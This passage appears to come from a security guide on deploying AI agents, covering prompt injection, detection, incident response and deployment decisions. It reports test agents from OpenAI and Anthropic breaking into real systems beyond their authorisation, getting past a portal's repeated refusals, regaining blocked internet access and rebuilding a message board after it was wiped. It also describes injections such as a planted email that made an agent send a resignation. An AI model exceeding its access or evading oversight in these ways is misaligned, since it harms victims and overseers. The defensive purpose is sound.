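- any attempt at a barred action or an unapproved recipient, even if the software blocked it;
- a new memory, scheduled task or permission soon after the agent read untrusted content;
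- a credential in use after its session ended, or from an unfamiliar machine;
- several refusals from one system followed by a success;
- any use of a decoy, such as an invented patient record that no real task needs.

Repeated refusals were a warning sign in the break-in at the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the portal had been refusing OpenAI's agent access before the agent found a way around the blocks.

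Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

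OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but was not using them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

OpenAI has since decided that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The clinic could adopt the same rule with little disruption, since receptionists would only have to answer the mail themselves during a pause. It would also need someone on call whenever the assistant runs. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on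 any day.

### Why stopping the model is not enough

Closing the chat window or shutting down the model ends one run of the agent, but the agent's credentials for mail, storage or payment services usually keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them at the service itself. Changing the user's password may not cut off access either, because many services let apps the user has already authorised stay connected.

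Scheduled tasks can restart a closed agent. In the AgentForger demonstration, closing the forged agent would have stopped it for five minutes at most. Queued messages, ordinary malware and other agents that the closed one started can also continue to have effects.

The owner therefore has to work from the inventory of everything the agent could reach. For each credential, the inventory should list the service that issued it and the person who can revoke it. If a service checks only a token's expiry date, revoking the token may have no effect until it expires, so the owner may have to disable the whole account. An agent with administrator rights may also have created accounts or keys that aren't in any inventory. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the intruders had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution.

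### The first hour after a suspected injection

Suppose the clinic's log shows that its assistant tried to send appointment details to an unknown address. The manager has to stop further harm without destroying the evidence. The times below are a rough guide.

| Minutes | Step | Evidence it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Note the time and the alert, then have the software refuse all the agent's tool calls. Leave the session open | The context window, with the suspect text and any action still waiting |
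| 5–10 | Export the list of scheduled tasks, triggers and queued messages, then disable them | Who or what created each task, and when |
| 10–20 | List every credential the agent held or could read, then revoke each at the service that issued it | Identifiers that link the agent to entries in that service's own log |
| 20–30 | Copy the logs elsewhere. If the agent ran code, disconnect its machine from the network and copy its disk and working memory before restarting it | Running programs, and log entries that the system might overwrite |
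| 30–40 | Export the agent's stored memories and settings, then stop it from loading them | Any planted rule, its date and the session that saved it |
| 40–50 | Save the suspect email or file in its original form, and search for copies | Hidden text and sender details that a screenshot would lose |
| 50–60 | List what the agent read, sent and changed after the suspect text arrived, and phone anyone who can still prevent harm | A first account of the damage, while people remember what they saw |

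If data is still leaving, the manager should revoke the credentials first, even if that loses some evidence. With a robot, the first step is to stop its movement safely. A small clinic probably can't copy a machine's working memory, so its plan should include the phone number of someone who can. Staff should practise the first three steps, since they may have to do them before an expert answers.

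### Clearing memory and restoring what changed

Once the evidence is safe, the owner can remove what the attacker planted. If each memory has a recorded source and date, staff can delete the memories the agent saved after it first read the hostile text, along with any later notes based on them. Without such records, it is safer to erase the whole memory or restore a copy from before the attack. Staff must also remove the email or document that contained the hostile text, or the agent may retrieve it and save the same instructions again. Attackers can also plant instructions in settings files, add-on skills and shared libraries.

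Staff can then use the log of tool calls to find what needs repair. They can reverse the changes one by one, starting with the latest, or restore the data from a backup that the agent couldn't alter. If the agent ran code on a machine, rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is more reliable than hunting for malware. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines. Nobody can make leaked data secret again, so staff need to tell the people it concerns.

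OpenAI restarted too soon after its agents caused an outage on 4 July. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. Tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had unauthorised internet access again. The rebuild had also wiped a message board on which the agents were exchanging information, but they soon made another. OpenAI now says it is setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The clinic could test the hostile email on an isolated copy of its assistant, then reconnect the assistant in stages, restoring permission to read first and permission to send last.

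### When laboratories' own agents reached real systems

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents working on tasks their own developers had set went beyond what those developers had authorised, and no outsider had injected anything.

| System | What the agents reached | When | Who noticed, and when | When the laboratory told the victim | What access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal datasets, service credentials and full control of at least one server | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face revoked credentials; OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model |
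| Medicare statistics portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia took the portal offline; OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved |
| Three organisations that Anthropic did not name | Parts of their infrastructure | From April | Anthropic on 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July |

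According to Hugging Face's timeline, as the blogger Dubach summarises it, the company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before staff began to stop the tests on 19 July.

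Anthropic found its three cases by looking for them after the Hugging Face intrusion. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* explains that the models were meant to find hidden text in a fictional exercise, but broke into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself. It had already compromised the company's application by then, so stopping reduced the harm but was not a substitute for an alarm.

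Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began the review and told the victims four days later, a much shorter delay than in the Medicare case. But the company checked 141,006 test sessions and missed one set, which contained a fourth intrusion, which happened in January. It found that intrusion in August, about seven months later, and CNA reports that it has notified those affected. When a company says its review found no further cases, possible victims should ask which records the review left out.

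These incidents can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would do the same, because the laboratories ran the models with fewer safeguards than their products have. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in one of these tests, and found that using ChatGPT's software and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A public website still needs its own logs and alarms, even if its owner has never connected an agent, because someone else's agent can visit it.

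### The Medicare delay, day by day

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Dates are in Australian Eastern time, which is why some other accounts put the access on 18 June.

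| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
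| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

The portal stayed exposed for the sum of three delays, in detection, notification and response:

$$54 + 29 + 5 = 88 \text{ days}.$$

The total would have been 59 days if OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly as it did, and about five days if the agency's own alarm had gone off on the first day. Better detection would have saved the most time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's 29-day delay is harder to excuse, because the company already knew about the intrusion and only had to tell someone.

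OpenAI reported the intrusion by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours. The email described the intrusion but introduced it as a "security vulnerability". TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* criticises the casual tone. A company whose agent has entered someone's system should phone the victim's security team as well as write, and give the time of access, the addresses the agent used and what the agent took.

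The first notice was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any, and Services Australia repeated this to its minister on 18 September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports OpenAI's later statement that the model had retrieved some. A victim should therefore replace every credential on the affected machine without waiting for a full account of the intrusion. It also needs old logs to check that account. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 30 days, the record of the intrusion would have been gone before the email arrived.

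OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records, and ministers called the impact minor. If patient files had been stolen, the same delay would have left people unable to protect themselves for almost three months.

OpenAI's review also found activity on other Australian sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first said three of these interactions were normal and involved access only to public information. OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. The Victorian agency would need to revoke that key whatever OpenAI's agents do next, because anyone else could have found it.

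Australia plans to make such notices compulsory. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the government accepted a review's recommendations in November, including reporting within a fixed time, but had not made clear how long companies would have. Firms that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to keep quiet.

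### Reporting flaws in AI products

Outside researchers reported most of the flaws described earlier, but a customer that finds an injection in its own logs can also report it privately to the vendor. The vendor will need the exact text, the product version, the settings and the record of tool calls, with personal data removed. Reporting the injection to the vendor doesn't replace any legal duty to tell the people whose data leaked.

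Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign CVE numbers, each for a defined range of products. Many are software vendors that number flaws in their own products. Others are security companies or public bodies, such as Spain's INCIBE, which assigned the numbers for the Unitree robots. If no other authority covers a product, the finder can usually apply to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme. A vendor that repairs a flaw on its own servers might not request a number, because customers have nothing to install. The lack of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence that a hosted assistant has had no flaws, and a buyer should ask for the vendor's own list of security fixes.

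After a vendor patches the software around a model, the model may still be as easy to mislead as before. Mezha's *OpenAI усунула вразливість ChatGPT, яка могла відкрити доступ до Gmail-акаунтів користувачів* reports that on 3 September 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw that Radware had found. The flaw let hidden instructions in an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool read a user's mailbox. Twenty-three days later, Radware reported its ZombieAgent attack, which also relied on hidden instructions.

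OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the first flaw, but Radware warned that such a theft could go unnoticed for weeks. After a fix, the owner should search the logs for earlier use of the flaw, then retry the original attack with different wording and through every other source the agent reads. If a reworded version still works, the vendor has blocked only one form of the attack, and the owner should keep the agent's permissions reduced.

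## Deciding whether to connect now, later or not at all

An owner who cuts an agent's permissions after an attack would have lost less by cutting them beforehand. Specialists disagree about when to give agents access and how much to give. Some would withhold any significant access until someone shows that agents are secure. Others would connect agents within limits that software enforces. Product developers tend to connect agents widely and fix weaknesses as they find them.

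### Three positions

The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues bluntly for withholding access. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security, August 2025), he writes that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and urges everyone to stop and think before deploying any. Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* summarises a related essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who think an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

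Schneier's later statements leave more room for using these systems. In February 2026 he, Brodt and colleagues wrote that treating injection as the first step of a longer attack gives defenders a set of countermeasures. He has since noted that Opus 5 resists injection better.

In December 2025, analysts at Gartner, a research and advisory firm, said that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* explains that the block should last until companies can manage the risks, which include expensive mistaken purchases and employees having the browser complete their security training for them.

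Willison, who named the lethal trifecta, would connect an agent within strict limits. David C recommends a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. At the clinic, an assistant reading a stranger's email could then do little more than send the opening hours. Willison doubts that browser agents can be limited well enough, and in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) remained sceptical of the whole category after OpenAI had explained its protections. In September 2026 Willison said that Anthropic was putting "a great deal of faith" in Claude Code's auto mode.

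The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies would allow agents only low-risk work, and want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent. ASD (2026) repeated its core advice in August, addressing individuals as well as organisations. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the ASD wants agents to gain autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. The joint guidance is not law, and the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote it, says only that organisations are "encouraged" to adopt it (NSA, 2026).

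OpenAI argues for hardening agents while people use them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training of its browser agent against injections that an AI attacker finds. In one of these attacks, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI wants people eventually to trust the agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the way to reach that level of trust is to invest heavily in automated attacks, training and rapid response.

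OpenAI has continued to widen access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, with stronger protections against misuse. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything". But OpenAI advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, so its case for wider access relies partly on limiting what agents can reach.

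### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C doubts that it will ever have a fix as good as the one for SQL injection, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

Several recent proofs support these admissions, though each depends on conditions that an owner can sometimes change. The most practical comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. She may have approved it, or an attacker may have invented the approval. If the agent cannot check, it has the same information in both cases and must pay with the same probability, $q$. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $q$ and refuses the genuine request with probability $1-q$, and

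$$q + (1-q) = 1.$$

Any change that reduces one error increases the other by the same amount. To avoid this trade-off, the agent needs more information. For example, if ordinary software looks up the approval in the finance system, the agent can tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem doesn't prove such a pair of cases exists for every agent, and they say defences are not futile. But they argue attackers can invent more kinds of claim than any set of checks will cover.

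They also tested how easily false claims deceive an agent. In each of 150 scenarios, a user gave an email assistant a task that did not authorise it to send anything. An attacking model could rewrite its email up to 15 times in each of three separate attempts. The rewritten emails got the assistant to send a message in 96.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user.

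Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, examine the numbers inside the model. Let $P$ be the distribution of the numbers that trusted instructions produce, and $Q$ the distribution for untrusted content. If both kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible detector mistakes one for the other with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big).$$

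The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the detector is wrong 1 percent of the time. The error disappears only if the distributions don't overlap, so the paper concludes that perfect prevention needs an enforced separation between control and content.

Two other results concern defences placed in front of the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If a wrapper gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the boundary of safety, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts also get through. The proof doesn't apply to systems that can reject a prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from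 Judgment* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise harmful prompts so that a filter with much less computing time than the model cannot reliably recognise them.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies where perfect enforcement remains possible. If a model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can always decide which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some rules, such as those about what a program will do when it runs. But software that checks every action before it happens, and can stop it, can enforce a list of banned actions exactly. A clinic can therefore perfectly block sending to any address that isn't in the patient's record, though it can't perfectly block "harmful advice". The theorem doesn't set a minimum error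 rate for guards in practice, so it doesn't show that filters are useless.

Developers can therefore make prompt injection rarer, and owners can make particular harmful actions impossible. This weakens the case for waiting until agents are "secure", because they may never be. It also means that owners will still need to limit what agents can do, even after developers harden the model.

### What the small number of confirmed losses means

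Supporters of wide access can point out that researchers have published many attacks but few confirmed losses. That low total doesn't show whether attackers can reach few agents, rarely try, or rarely succeed, or whether most losses go unnoticed or unreported.

The history of SQL injection suggests that the number of attacks depends heavily on exposure. David C notes that attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had fixed the flaw. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that harmful AI incidents have surged as more people use AI, but her count covers all kinds of harm, so it is weak evidence about injection.

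An owner can at least measure detection in their own organisation by planting harmless test compromises. If staff notice a share $d$ of them, and there were $L$ real compromises that were equally easy to notice, the chance that staff saw none of the real ones is

$$(1-d)^L.$$

If the chance $d$ of detecting each compromise is 0.9, two compromises would both go unnoticed only 1 percent of the time, so a year with no detections is good evidence that few or none occurred. If $d$ is 0.1, ten compromises would all go unnoticed 35 percent of the time. A vendor that reports no known abuse should be able to give its own value of $d$.

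### Does use make agents safer?

OpenAI's testing gives some support to the idea that agents improve as developers find and fix weaknesses, but progress is uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat, and failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

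Developers can also do much of this hardening without exposing customers to the risk. OpenAI's automated attacker found the resignation attack by trying attacks on a simulated agent. Real use does teach developers more about what attackers try. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. But a developer could learn some of this from a small release with narrow permissions.

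Meanwhile, people can become careless as they use a system. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how an organisation comes to treat departures from its rules as normal, often because nothing has gone wrong yet. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example. Johann Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on Embrace The Red, applies the idea to companies that gradually come to rely on the output of language models, although those models remain unreliable. Willison (2025), in a response with the same title, asks whether anyone will care before a prompt injection causes a loss that makes headlines.

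Claude Code users approve nearly every request, which fits Rehberger's account. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because users can become less careful even as a model gets better at resisting attacks. If training cuts the attack success rate to a fifth of what it was, but reassured owners give agents access to ten times as much, the expected harm doubles.

Owners can notice this drift more easily by giving every exception an expiry date and listing, before they connect the agent, the events that will make them reduce its access.

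### Who gains and who is harmed

The Decoder objects to OpenAI comparing prompt injection to scams. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its agent, so the comparison shifts responsibility to users.

OpenAI asks users to protect themselves, for instance by giving narrow instructions, and there is evidence that this helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads that each combined a request the user had authorised with an outside message the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34 percent. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent and zero respectively.

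Such instructions can't protect people the user hasn't thought about. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no say in another customer's choice of assistant. If the clinic's assistant leaks appointments, the patients are harmed, while the vendor keeps its fee and the clinic has already saved the staff time. An owner shouldn't accept a risk to outsiders just because the owner's own expected loss is small.

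### The cost of waiting

If fixed replies handle 180 messages a day at the clinic, and a receptionist would need two minutes for each, waiting takes up six hours of staff time a day. The clinic could save some of that time without a language model, for example by letting patients look up their appointments on a website.

The fear of falling behind rivals has less support. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that AI use among US firms generally rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. These figures show that rivals are adopting the tools, but not that a company which waits a year will lose money.

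A ban can also fail because staff ignore it. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread through companies. When employees connect their own AI assistants to work email, the company has no log of what the assistants do and no way to revoke their access. This is a reason to offer staff an approved tool with narrow permissions and block other tools at the network, rather than approve whatever staff already use.

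OpenAI also held back in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, after another incident, it paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases show that a company with a strong commercial reason to continue can still stop when it has a specific fault to fix. However, they concern agents that exceeded their assignments, not injection, and they don't show how long a customer should wait.

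A customer who decides to wait needs an equally specific condition for connecting later, such as the vendor adding a way to restrict recipients, because otherwise the wait could go on indefinitely.

### The legal minimum

Three European Union laws set security duties, mostly for the companies that make AI products. The dates for the AI Act reflect an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that took effect in July 2026.

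| Law | Security duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw | 11 September 2026 |
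| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must design products securely and supply security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard | 20 January 2027 |

Many office assistants fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, which have their own rules. A buyer should therefore ask which of these laws the vendor believes cover the product.

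The United States has no general federal law on how securely an organisation must connect an AI agent, but rules for particular sectors still apply. For example, health providers must protect electronic patient records, and makers of connected medical devices must give the regulator a plan for handling security flaws. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is aimed at developers of the most powerful models, not their customers.

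An owner can comply with all of this and still connect an agent that a stranger could use to empty an account.

### A decision procedure

An owner can make the decision separately for each tool:

1. Assume that an attacker controls the model, and write down the worst he could do with the tool.
2. Cross out any effect that a limit outside the model makes impossible. Count a limit only after someone has tried to break it.
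3. For each effect that remains, write down whether anyone can undo it in time, and how many people it could reach, including those who never agreed to the risk.
4. Look for tests in which attackers adapted to this product, in a similar set-up, and could try repeatedly.

The answers lead to one of four decisions:

| Worst effect that remains | Decision |
|---|---|
| Someone can fully undo it in time | Connect now, with logs and a review date |
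| A lasting loss with a fixed cap, which falls on the owner | Connect if adaptive tests suggest that the owner can afford the expected loss |
| A lasting but minor loss to a few other people | Require approval for each action, or wait for a stronger limit |
| Serious injury, or lasting harm to many people | Do not connect the tool, whatever the model's test results |

The last row disregards test results because no practical test could be long enough. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95 percent confidence). Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 consecutive failed attacks, and a new kind of attack could make the result obsolete.

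What counts as minor or serious remains a matter of judgement. Amer and colleagues suggest naming the people who can challenge such judgements and suspend the system, and giving them enough information and time to do both.

### A research assistant, a payment agent and a hospital robot

A **read-only research assistant** that searches the public web without logins or private files can do little harm, so the owner can connect it now. A hostile page could make its summary false, but the user can check the sources before relying on it. If the owner later adds the company's internal documents, the assistant will still be read-only, but it will have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because a request for a web page can carry data out. The owner should then keep web searches and internal documents in separate sessions with no shared memory.

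A **payment agent** that can pay anyone fails the procedure, because a bank may be unable to recover the money. The Decoder finds it hard to justify using agents for banking while injection remains unsolved, which seems right for this kind of agent. The owner can reduce the danger by letting the agent pay only suppliers on a list it cannot edit, with a daily cap and a one-day delay before money leaves. Staff who review the queue each day can then cancel bad payments. After testing these limits, the owner can connect the agent for regular bills.

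A person should continue to handle changes to a supplier's bank details and can check them by phone, as the clinic's receptionist does with a patient's new address.

A **hospital robot** that carries medicines through public corridors puts patients and visitors at risk without their agreement, and some of them can't move out of its way. Nobody can undo a broken hip or a wrong dose. The model should therefore not control the robot's maximum speed, emergency stop or drawer locks. A separate controller should limit speed and force, and a nurse should open each drawer with a badge and check the medicine against the patient's record.

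With those limits in place, the model could choose the next stop from a fixed list of wards. Before connecting the model, the hospital should have a tester take full control of the robot's main computer and try to exceed the speed limit, open a drawer and block a fire exit. The first two attempts should fail. The third may succeed, so the hospital should wait to connect the model until staff can push the robot aside by hand with its power off.
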